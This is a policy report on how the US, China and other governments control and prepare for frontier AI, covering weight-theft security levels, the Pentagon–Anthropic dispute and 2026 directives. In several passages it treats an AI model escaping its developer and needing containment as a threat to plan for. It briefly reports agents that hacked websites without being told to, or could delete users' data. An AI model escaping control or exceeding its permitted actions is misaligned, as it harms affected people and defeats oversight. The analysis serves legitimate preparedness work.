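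### From security standards to a government project

The forms of state control below run roughly from the mildest to the most drastic.

| Form of control | What would change inside a company | Who decides what to build |
|---|---|---|
| Security standards | Locked-down servers, few people with access to model weights, outside tests of defenses | The company |
| Vetting of staff | Background checks, reports of foreign contacts, limits on what some employees can see | The company |
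| Classified work | Separate rooms, networks and teams whose members cannot discuss their work with colleagues | The company, except on classified projects |
| Conditions on contracts | New usage rules, and perhaps a modified model, for government customers | The company, under pressure from a customer |
| Partial state direction ("soft nationalization") | Officials with a veto over releases, a seat on the board or a claim on computing power | The company and the government together |
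| Single government project | Staff of former rivals under one chain of command, with commercial products second | The government |

Parts of the first four already exist. Section 1513 of the defense law passed in December 2025 requires the Pentagon to write physical and cybersecurity standards for AI contractors. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, point out that the Pentagon must weigh the benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. They expect it to favor speed, because Hegseth declared in a January strategy memo that "speed wins". Section 6601 covers theft and sabotage by foreign states more directly, according to Kraus, but it only calls for guidance from the National Security Agency. A company that doesn't want defense contracts could ignore both sections.

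Vetting would disrupt companies more than its place near the top of the table suggests. Many AI researchers are foreign citizens, and the US government normally gives security clearances only to its own citizens. A company that required clearances for its most important work would have to take some of its best people off that work.

Under soft nationalization, a company keeps its owners and profits, but officials get a say in its main decisions. The government can gain that say in several ways, including by taking a stake in the company. In 2025, it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. Whether a stake in an AI developer made the developer safer or more secure would depend on how officials used their influence.

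### Protecting model weights

Theft is the danger that most clearly calls for government help. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why model weights are the obvious target. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but a thief with the weights could run the model for less than a cent per 750 words, with no safeguards or monitoring. RAND interviewed 32 people, including 14 frontier AI company employees and six government security specialists, and identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and breaking in with weapons.

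RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should resist. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor authentication and regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, and outside security reviews |
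| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Far fewer people with access, through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, and hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Specially built facilities and carefully sourced hardware |

The hardware limit in SL4 slows the theft of a model's weights but still lets customers receive text, because the weights are very large files and the model's answers are small. A thief could copy a two-terabyte model in about 27 minutes over a connection that carries ten gigabits a second. If the hardware let out only one megabyte a second, copying would take 23 days, and guards would have much longer to notice.

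SL4 and SL5 differ mainly in how much effort the attacker makes. A leading state can mount SL4 operations more than 100 times a year, but even the most advanced states rarely mount SL5 operations. Foreign leaders would make an exception for a model they believed would decide the balance of power, so an AI company needs better security as other governments come to take AGI seriously.

The Institute for Security and Technology found that no leading company met SL5 in 2026, and the most specific public claims fall well short of it. In May 2025, Anthropic said it had adopted protections meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated state attackers. That level of protection is close to SL3. A speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, said that developers sometimes still kept model weights on researchers' own hardware and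 laptops. Any company that did so would fail SL2.

No company could have been certified at SL5 either, because nobody had finished writing the requirements. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, concentrates on measures that take years, such as constructing facilities and buying hardware, and leaves many others to later versions. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, calls for a national effort to reach SL5 sooner. He warns that AI will also make less well-funded attackers more dangerous, and proposes that the government help secure private companies without taking them over.

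Even perfect protection of weights would leave the research behind them exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) says a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass on some techniques. It counts 44 ways to steal such knowledge and proposes a separate set of five security levels. Hardware limits cannot stop ideas from spreading this way, so a government that wanted to protect ideas as well as weights would have to restrict people. This is the best security argument for going beyond standards to vetting and classified work. Such restrictions would also do the most harm to research, because researchers make progress partly by talking to one another.

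### Gladstone AI's two reports

Gladstone AI, a small American company that advises the government on AI risks, has given some of the most alarming accounts of security at the leading companies. The State Department commissioned Gladstone's first report, *Defense in Depth* (2024), but did not endorse its findings. Over more than a year, Gladstone spoke to more than 200 people, including officials, outside experts and employees of frontier AI companies. It concluded that advanced AI could threaten national security through deliberate misuse and loss of control. It recommended that Congress create a new agency, require companies to get the agency's permission to train the most powerful models, and ban training above a certain amount of computing power.

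Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone interviewed specialists in intelligence, special operations and data centers for *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), and visited a data center with former special forces personnel. They reported that an attack costing about $20,000 could disable a $2 billion data center for six months or more. The first report recommended that the government license companies, while this one examined what it would take to secure a government-backed project.

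Both reports rely heavily on unnamed sources, and Gladstone withheld some details of the attacks for security reasons, so outsiders can't check much of the evidence. Employees who were worried about their companies may also have been more willing to talk. The claims about poor security deserve more confidence than those about loss of control, because RAND reached a similar view of security by a more transparent method and the interviewees had seen the buildings and networks themselves. Their claims about loss of control were mostly opinions about systems that did not yet exist.

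### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is an example of the government trying to control a company through a contract. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) gives most of the dates. In July 2025, Anthropic and three other American companies signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Pentagon later wanted Anthropic's Claude models to be available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic asked to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

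A Congressional Research Service note (2026) cites reports that the military used Anthropic's Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that Anthropic then asked the Pentagon how it had been used. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the end of the week to accept his terms, according to Brookings' *Does the Anthropic Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI*. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. He signed the formal determination on March 3.

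The government usually gives the "supply-chain risk" label to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Hegseth used two laws to apply it to Anthropic, which challenged them in separate courts on March 9.

The first law covers defense purchasing. In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under that law as "unlawful retaliation" for Anthropic's public statements, according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). The judge also struck down Hegseth's order that defense contractors stop all business with Anthropic.

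The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, gave Hegseth more discretion. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority required only a reasonable finding of risk, not malice by the company. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice.

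The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but cannot forbid contractors to use Claude elsewhere. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that had favored the executive.

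The Pentagon was reasonably concerned that soldiers could die if a model refused an instruction during an operation, and most people would want an elected government to decide how its armed forces fight. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after delivery. The court still thought that Anthropic's having trained the model and being able in theory to update it was enough to justify the designation. By that reasoning, almost any software supplier could be a risk.

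But the Pentagon could have dealt with its concern by buying from another company. By May it had agreements with several other AI companies for "lawful operational use" on classified networks, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Some of those suppliers also set limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. If that is accurate, the Pentagon objected less to the limits than to Anthropic's insistence on enforcing them, or to Anthropic's public criticism.

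Canceling the contract alone would have cost Anthropic little, which helps to explain why Hegseth went further. Even if the company had earned the full $200 million in a single year, that would have been about 0.4% of its revenue, which was running at more than $47 billion a year in May. The government could do much more damage by frightening away Anthropic's other customers.

Seventeen former national security officials argued in an October brief that this power could be used against any company that fell out of favor, and that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before completing the required review. They also warned that the power would discourage developers from adding safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reported that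 a think tank aligned with Trump supported the Pentagon by citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI. A company that publicly calls its product dangerous makes it easier for a government to claim exceptional powers over the company, including for purposes the company never intended.

The government also found it hard to do without Anthropic. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported in May that the White House was moving toward reconciling with the company because its best models were too powerful to ignore. The Commerce Department's June export order on two of those models lasted only 18 days. One part of the government treated Anthropic as a danger while another wanted its help, which suggests the government had no settled policy on controlling frontier developers.

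### One project or several

A single government project would end disputes over contract terms, because the government would own the models. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson of the research nonprofit Forethought expected such a project to reduce racing among Western companies, but were unsure how it would affect security and the race with China. They tentatively concluded that it would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

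It is uncertain whether merging the leading companies into a single project would improve security. Suppose three companies have similar models and each has an independent 10% chance a year of losing its weights to a foreign state. The chance that at least one loses them is 27%. A single project with the same defenses would reduce this to 10%, and better defenses would reduce it further. But the project would also be a more valuable target than any one company. If rival states concentrated their spying on it and raised the chance of theft above 27%, the merger would make security worse. The government could avoid that risk by helping all three companies reach SL5.

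A merger could speed up research by pooling chips. If four equal companies combined their computers, the merged project would have four times the computing power of any one of them. At the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Aschenbrenner described, that equals about seven months of progress. This gain would happen only once, and it would be lost if moving staff, settling ownership and getting clearances delayed research by more than seven months. The project would also lose the pressure of competition and probably some of the revenue that pays for new data centers.

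The strongest argument for a single project is that it could pause for safety without another American company overtaking it, though its leaders might still not pause if they were thinking mainly about China. Secrecy would also remove outside checks. Hugging Face was free to publish what had happened to it, but staff on a classified project would have far fewer people to tell if their superiors ignored a warning.

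The project would put the most capable AI under one chain of command, and the Anthropic dispute gives a reason to worry about that. A cabinet secretary used a law meant for untrustworthy suppliers against a company that had publicly disagreed with him. The company could resist because it had its own money, lawyers and customers. The head of a government project who objected to an order would have none of these, and the President could replace him.

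China's reaction would depend partly on how the United States presented the project, but a merger of every leading company under military protection would be hard to present as harmless. China might respond with a similar project. RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) suggests that this would raise the stakes. In the eight possible futures it describes, either the United States or its adversaries tend to gain a good deal of power when development is centralized, while the results are more mixed when it is decentralized. The futures are illustrations without probabilities, so they cannot show which country would win, but they suggest that centralization is a poor choice for a government that is unsure of winning.

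On present evidence, the case for merging the companies into a single project is weak. SL5 security, vetting for the few employees who handle model weights and the most valuable research, and inspectors with access to unreleased models would address most of the dangers that supporters of a merger describe, and none of these measures requires one. The case would be stronger if several companies failed to secure their models even with government help, or if competition between them made it impossible to stop a clearly dangerous model. Before any merger, Congress would need to decide who could inspect the project, who could refuse an order to use its models inside the United States, and when the government would have to give up control.

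## What the United States government has done

By early December 2026, the US government had set up several bodies to deal with advanced AI, and Congress had ordered the Pentagon to prepare a policy for AGI. But the government had not published a plan for who would do what if AGI arrived or a model escaped. Officials talk about AI often, so the organizations, money and plans they commit are better evidence than their speeches of how seriously they take the danger.

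### A scale of seriousness

A government that is fully prepared for an emergency has six things:

1. public statements by senior officials that the danger is real
2. a body responsible for dealing with it
3. staff and money for that body
4. a written plan saying who would do what
5. rehearsals of the plan
6. legal authority to carry it out, even if a company refuses to help

The federal government has all six kinds of preparation for hurricanes. Officials warn about hurricanes every year, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency has thousands of staff and a disaster fund. The National Response Framework divides the work among departments, the agency runs exercises with the states, and the Stafford Act lets the President release aid.

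The later items on the list usually take more effort than the earlier ones, but they don't have to come in order. A government can have legal powers and no plan for using them. It can also be very active on AI in general while doing little about AGI. For example, an office that buys chatbots for civil servants may have a director and a large budget but would be no help if a developer announced that it had a million expert programmers.

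### From Biden's memorandum to the Genesis Mission

President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024. It gave CAISI's predecessor its testing role, and an accompanying framework barred national security agencies from some uses of AI. The public text named responsible bodies but did not set out a response to an AI emergency. President Trump rescinded and replaced the memorandum in June 2026, as Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) reports. CAISI continued testing under its own agreements with the companies.

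Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was mainly about growth. A White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says the plan called for removing "onerous regulations" that held back American AI. The plan left out AGI, but it recommended that federal cybersecurity officials add AI to their incident response playbooks, which would be a modest start on a written plan.

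In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), the Secretary of Energy is in charge of the mission, which draws on the national laboratories' scientists, supercomputers and data. CIO Dive reports that the mission's platform will provide computing power, AI models, secure access to federal datasets and tools for running experiments with AI.

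The order's opening, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), describes a "race for global technology dominance" in AI, and the order later compares the mission to the Manhattan Project. Its purpose is to give scientists better tools, and companies remain free to build whatever models they choose. The U.S.-China Commission had proposed a crash program for AGI a year earlier, but the order does not create one.

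### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

Section 1535 of the defense law passed in December 2025 is the clearest federal instruction to prepare for AGI. It required the Secretary of Defense to set up the AI Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The committee's co-chairs are the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Its members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, four under secretaries and the Pentagon's chief AI officer.

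The U.S. Congress gave the committee six duties:

- writing a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including AGI
- forecasting which technologies could lead to AGI
- assessing whether adversaries are pursuing AGI and how they might use AI
- studying how advanced AI in military networks would affect commanders
- drawing up a strategy for adopting and overseeing such AI, including ways for people to override it and an estimate of the money and staff required
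- developing options for defending against adversaries' use of AGI

These duties cover only part of Mitre's list of five problems. The committee has to consider adversaries' new weapons, shifts in military power and control of the Pentagon's own AI, but it does not have to plan for a model escaping from an American company or a rival government panicking at news of an American breakthrough.

The committee must meet at least every three months and report to Congress by January 31, 2027. Basumallik and colleagues noted in a July 2026 analysis that it might meet only three or four times before then. Congress gave it no dedicated staff or budget, so its members, who already have demanding jobs, may hand the work to subordinates with less power to settle disputes. However, the Pentagon has used similar committees to make progress on software and autonomous systems.

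As of June 30, 2026, no public source showed whether the Pentagon had set up the committee or held a meeting. The law does not require the Pentagon to announce either, so the lack of an announcement is only weak evidence that neither had happened. In March, Senator Jim Banks wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days. Such letters matter because the committee's only public deadline is for its report. The Deputy Secretary must publish the unclassified part of the report, which should show whether the members did serious work.

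The law ends the committee on December 31, 2027, unless Congress extends it. At the pace the AI Futures Project measured, superhuman AI would arrive a few months after that date at the earliest. Basumallik and colleagues report that, as of July, the drafts of the fiscal 2027 defense law dealt with autonomous weapons, AI procurement and adversaries' AI capabilities. Their account does not mention any new staff or money for the committee.

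Section 1533 of the same law has an even slower timetable. It requires a standard way of assessing the AI models the Pentagon already uses, due by June 2027, with the first round of assessments due by January 2028. Systems with fewer than 500 users a year are exempt, though a very powerful model might well have few authorized users.

### The directives of June 2026

Trump signed two directives on AI security in the first week of June 2026. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), created the classified cyber tests and the voluntary 30-day period of government access before release. It also directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency. AI companies and infrastructure operators can use the clearinghouse to coordinate how they find software flaws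 and distribute fixes.

The clearinghouse is a no-regret measure, because hospitals and banks need those repairs whether or not AGI is near. But the order says that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models, so a developer can decline to take part and still release its model.

The memorandum that replaced Biden's came three days later. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is mostly about getting commercial AI into military and intelligence work quickly, and it does not mention AGI. Three of its instructions would still help in an AGI emergency:

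- The government's personnel office must start setting up a reserve of outside AI experts who can help with national security problems. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had wanted people who could quickly analyze an unfamiliar AI system.
- Defense, energy and intelligence officials must offer companies help with protecting their most advanced AI, which can include vetting staff and securing data centers. This is close to what Sella Nevo and other security specialists recommend.
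- The Director of National Intelligence must give priority to collecting and analyzing information on foreign AI.

The reserve and the company partnerships were due by October 3, 2026. NSPM-11 provides no money, because a president can only direct agencies to spend what Congress has given them.

After its dispute with Anthropic, the administration also wants contracts to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on. This would stop a supplier from cutting off soldiers during an operation. But in an emergency, a developer that discovered a dangerous fault in its model could not switch off the military's copies itself. It would have to persuade officials to do so, and the memorandum does not specify which ones.

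Analysts disagree about what the directives show. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from governing AI carefully to adopting it fast. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, thinks the administration was becoming more cautious after giving companies a fairly free hand. Both have a point, because Trump wanted the armed forces to use AI sooner and also wanted to stop thieves and hackers from exploiting it, though neither aim amounts to preparing for AGI. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes both aims in the memorandum.

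### The events of autumn 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks that the companies promised to set up:

- controls that monitor what models can do and stop them from breaking into other systems
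- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of the company's board that receives the others' reports and makes sure problems are fixed

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. *US AI accord* (Business Standard) points out that it also provides no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, so each company could choose its own examiner. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting without signing (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not explain how it would work.

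The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. The term would therefore apply even to a spam filter. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the President's science adviser had 60 days, until November 28, to submit draft legislative language defining the term.

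The order makes planning slightly harder, because officials no longer have a separate word for AI far better than the best humans. It has also had odd results. In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office but left its programs unchanged, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. By law, the head of that office sits on the committee that is supposed to study AGI.

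On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three other officials: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to the President and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump told them to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organizations, among others.

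The Force has 120 days, or until February 1, 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the role the government should play. It must also review how companies tell agencies about hacks and other failures. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter, says the Force will recommend ways to improve the federal response under existing authorities. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) says the recommendations will cover improvements "including" those under existing authorities, which would leave room to ask Congress for new powers.

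The Force soon focused mainly on incident reporting, starting when it demanded disclosure after Anthropic reported the visa applications. On October 17, Clayton said the Force was considering mandatory reporting, and that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". According to MeriTalk, he also said that a company was responsible if its product hacked a website. He wanted companies and agencies to have a prompt, complete process for reporting harms and coordinating their responses.

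The Justice Department created its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memo dated October 13 and announced it on November 5. National Law Review (2026) says the task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases, recommend enforcement priorities, write guidance for prosecutors and act as the department's contact with Clayton's group. Its members come from the FBI, the National Security Division and other parts of the department. Prosecutors may have to notify the task force before opening a case, which could slow them down, but they do not appear to need its approval.

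The task force will probably be most useful against people who use AI to commit crimes. Executive Order 14409 had already directed prosecutors to prioritize such cases. The main federal hacking law generally requires intent, so it fits a criminal who sends an AI agent to rob a bank much better than a developer whose agent broke into a website without being told to. Clayton's statement that companies are responsible may be sound policy, but it does not settle whether they have broken the law.

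The task force also absorbs a group that the Attorney General set up in January, after a presidential order, to challenge state AI laws in court. California already requires developers to report some serious incidents, so the Justice Department could be challenging a state's reporting rules while the White House designs its own.

Americans voted for a new Congress on November 3. Anger over data centers had unsettled some races, according to WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026). In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, 71% wanted stricter limits on AI and 73% opposed a new data center in their community. The new Congress takes office on January 3, 2027, and any bills the old one has not passed by then will lapse. The Pentagon committee's findings and the Force's report are both due about four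 weeks later, so the new members will decide whether to turn any recommendations into law.

### How far each measure goes

The table rates the measures by their public record. "Responsible body" means only that someone has the job, not that anyone has done it.

| Measure | Steps on the scale | Main weakness in an AGI emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | Statement, responsible body | No longer in force |
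| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Statement | Recommendations only, with nothing on AGI |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Statement, responsible body, staff and computers | Its purpose is scientific research |
| Section 1535, December 2025 | Statement, responsible body | No staff or budget of its own |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Statement, responsible bodies, a procedure for testing | Voluntary and limited to cyber capabilities |
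| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Statement, responsible bodies, some power over contractors | No public emergency plan |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Statement | Nobody can enforce it directly |
| Renaming order, September 2026 | Statement | Changes only the wording |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Statement, responsible body | No published budget or new powers |
| Justice Department task force, October 2026 | Responsible body, existing staff and criminal laws | Acts mainly after a crime |

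None of the measures includes a rehearsal for an AGI emergency. Section 1505 of the 2025 defense law requires tabletop exercises on the command of military cyber operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). NSPM-11 allows agencies and companies to hold joint exercises in which testers attack AI systems to find weaknesses. Neither kind of exercise would show whether the Principals Committee and a developer could work together to shut down an escaped model. Some officials have practiced such decisions in RAND's exercises.

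The government has made almost as little progress on legal authority. None of these measures gives a president clear power to stop a developer from running a model in its own data center. The FTC might be able to enforce the accord to some extent, because it can sue companies for deceiving consumers. If a company advertised that it followed the accord but secretly did not, the agency could argue that the claim was deceptive. But such a case would take months or years, and would come after any harm the violation had caused.

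### What the Super Intelligence Force changes

Trump's choice of Jay Clayton, the national intelligence chief, as AI czar gives his AI policy a strong national security dimension, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. The last person to hold a similar White House role was David Sacks, a technology investor. Clayton called AI a "national security issue" in September, though he also rejected calls to pause its development, according to WBOI's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*.

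The appointment has a practical advantage. Clayton already receives secret intelligence on foreign labs, and a good reporting system would also give him incident reports from US companies, so he would be unusually well placed to notice if both showed the same danger. Congress would need to make sure that giving one official both kinds of information did not weaken the limits on domestic spying.

The choice of the Force's other leaders also makes more sense than the announcement suggests. Kupor's office is responsible for the reserve of outside experts. Michael belongs to the Pentagon's AGI committee by law, so he could pass its findings to the White House before it reports to Congress. But none of the leaders is from the NSA or the Commerce Department, which test frontier models, or from Homeland Security, which would help contain an escaped model.

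The skeptical view is that Trump has renamed an old policy. The Force's published mandate gives it no budget or power to give companies orders, and all four of its leaders have other full-time jobs. The Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence agencies and does not regulate businesses. Trump has called fears about AI a "hoax", according to WSVN, and ranks staying ahead of China above public concerns about the technology.

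The skeptics are right so far about money and powers. Clayton's appointment is also weaker evidence about AGI than about AI in general, because the incidents he has discussed, such as visa forms and hacked websites, involved present-day agents. The renaming lets officials call "super intelligence" a security issue without a view on whether machines will soon outperform people. Securitization theory predicts that a leader who believed the country's survival was at stake would ask for exceptional powers, and Clayton has not done so.

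Still, the Force's actions in its first two weeks went beyond a change of name. It demanded disclosure, and Clayton says he told Anthropic to help the organizations its models had affected. A mandatory reporting rule would go further, but it would need a basis in law. Companies could challenge an order to report unless Congress had renewed the Defense Production Act, which Biden's reporting requirement relied on, or passed a new law.

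Supporters of a stronger Force want it to concentrate on security. In RealClearPolitics' *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026), Frances Townsend, a former homeland security adviser to President George W. Bush, argues that the Force has a chance to strengthen national security. The February report will show whether Clayton agrees, and how he would do it. The report would answer much of the skeptics' case if it named the official in charge when a model escapes, set a reporting deadline and asked Congress for a power to halt a model, but would confirm that case if it only surveyed risks and opportunities in general terms.

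### What may exist in secret

The government may have a plan that it has not made public. NSPM-11 required a classified annex by September 3, 2026, and the Pentagon committee's report may have one too. The tests under Executive Order 14409 are also classified. The United States has kept emergency plans secret before. Since the 1950s, officials have drafted orders for a president to sign after a nuclear attack or similar disaster, and the government has never published the current ones.

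The public text of NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response", which includes detecting a failure and recovering from it, but never uses the term again. The annex might assign that work to an agency, or the definition might be left over from an earlier draft. The definition covers malfunctions, attacks and lost data, so even a secret plan based on it might deal with ordinary failures rather than AGI.

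Some of the missing steps would be easier to keep secret than others. The government publishes only totals for its intelligence budgets, so it could be paying for a small AGI planning staff without saying so. Senior officials could also rehearse a crisis in private. But Congress cannot secretly pass a general law binding companies, and an order based on an existing law could still end up in court.

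The government would also have to share a secret plan with the engineers at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic who would do much of the work of containing an escaped model. In mid-October, Clayton was still deciding how those companies should report incidents and who should respond. Any existing plan for a much worse emergency had apparently not settled those basic questions.

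## What other governments have done

The United States has several AI bodies but no published plan for an AI emergency. China, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Canada have each prepared differently. None has taken all six steps on the scale of seriousness, which runs from public statements to legal authority.

### China's emergency plan

China comes closest to having a written plan. In February 2025, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council (China's cabinet) issued a new National Emergency Response Plan. It mentions "AI security" once, in a long list of things for officials to monitor that also includes earthquakes, infectious diseases, plant pests and unusual movements in financial markets. The plan's separate list of emergencies leaves out AI. Accounts of the plan often overstate AI's place in it, saying that it puts AI incidents beside earthquakes and epidemics.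 No agency has named responsibility for AI incidents, which would probably fall under cybersecurity, handled by the Cyberspace Administration of China.

In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) take AI's inclusion on the monitoring list as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. This is weak evidence, because the list also includes plant pests. They have better evidence from April 2025, when President Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should set up systems to monitor AI, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies.

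The plan doesn't mention AI developers, but it gives duties to any organization involved in an emergency. If a Chinese company's model escaped and officials treated this as an emergency, the response would go roughly as follows:

1. The company acts immediately to control the model. It reports truthfully to the local Party committee or government, asks for any help it needs and sends updates.
2. Local officials check the report and pass it up. If the incident could become serious, they must do this at once, whatever its current grade.
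3. Provincial leaders normally direct the response to incidents in the top two of four grades. Beijing can take over by setting up a national command group.
4. After an incident of the highest grade, central government investigators establish the cause and who was responsible.

Chinese officials can requisition property and, while a warning is in force, order businesses to stop operating. These powers would probably cover a data center. No American law clearly lets a president order a developer to stop running a model, so China is well ahead on legal authority. Under the Chinese plan, officials must also escalate their response decisively to unlikely but extreme events, and the agencies that write specialized plans must hold regular drills.

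The procedure has two weaknesses in an AI emergency. First, it relies on local officials to pass on bad news. In January 2020, officials in Wuhan played down the first COVID-19 cases, although Chinese law had banned late and false reports of emergencies since 2007. The new plan repeats the ban and tells anyone who learns of an emergency to report it, for example by calling the police. Second, many Chinese developers release open-weight models, and a company that shuts down its own servers can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

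### Guidance for AI companies

TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, has issued more detailed guidance on emergencies involving generative AI services, such as chatbots and image generators. It took comments for two weeks in December 2024 and adopted the final version in September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Closed consultation on TC260 guide to generated artificial intelligence service security emergency*. The guidance sorts incidents into four levels of severity and ten categories, including cyberattacks and tampering with models. Under the guidance, companies should prepare for incidents, monitor what goes into and comes out of their models, respond quickly when incidents occur and review their response afterwards.

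MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) explains that the guidelines grade an incident's severity by the importance of the affected service and its data, the business losses and the harm to society. These criteria work for a chatbot that leaks medical records, but less well for an unreleased model that escapes from a research laboratory, because there is no service to grade and there may be no losses on the first day.

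The guidance is also voluntary, and its main concern may be censorship. Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) describes it as a content control standard that also covers cyberattacks. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* says that China's generative AI standards as a group reflect leaders' worries about output the Party finds objectionable, and that companies in a hurry to release new models may not fully follow them. China is nevertheless promoting similar rules abroad. ITU's *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management* (2026) records that China's industry ministry submitted draft guidelines on managing AI security incidents to a United Nations agency in August 2026.

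OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. Zhang and colleagues report that central regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. China's computer emergency team warned that OpenClaw could misunderstand an instruction and delete a user's emails or important business data. The restrictions show that Beijing can act fast against a product it considers unsafe, though telling state employees not to use a program is much easier than finding a model that is copying itself.

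### Planning for accidents and planning for AGI

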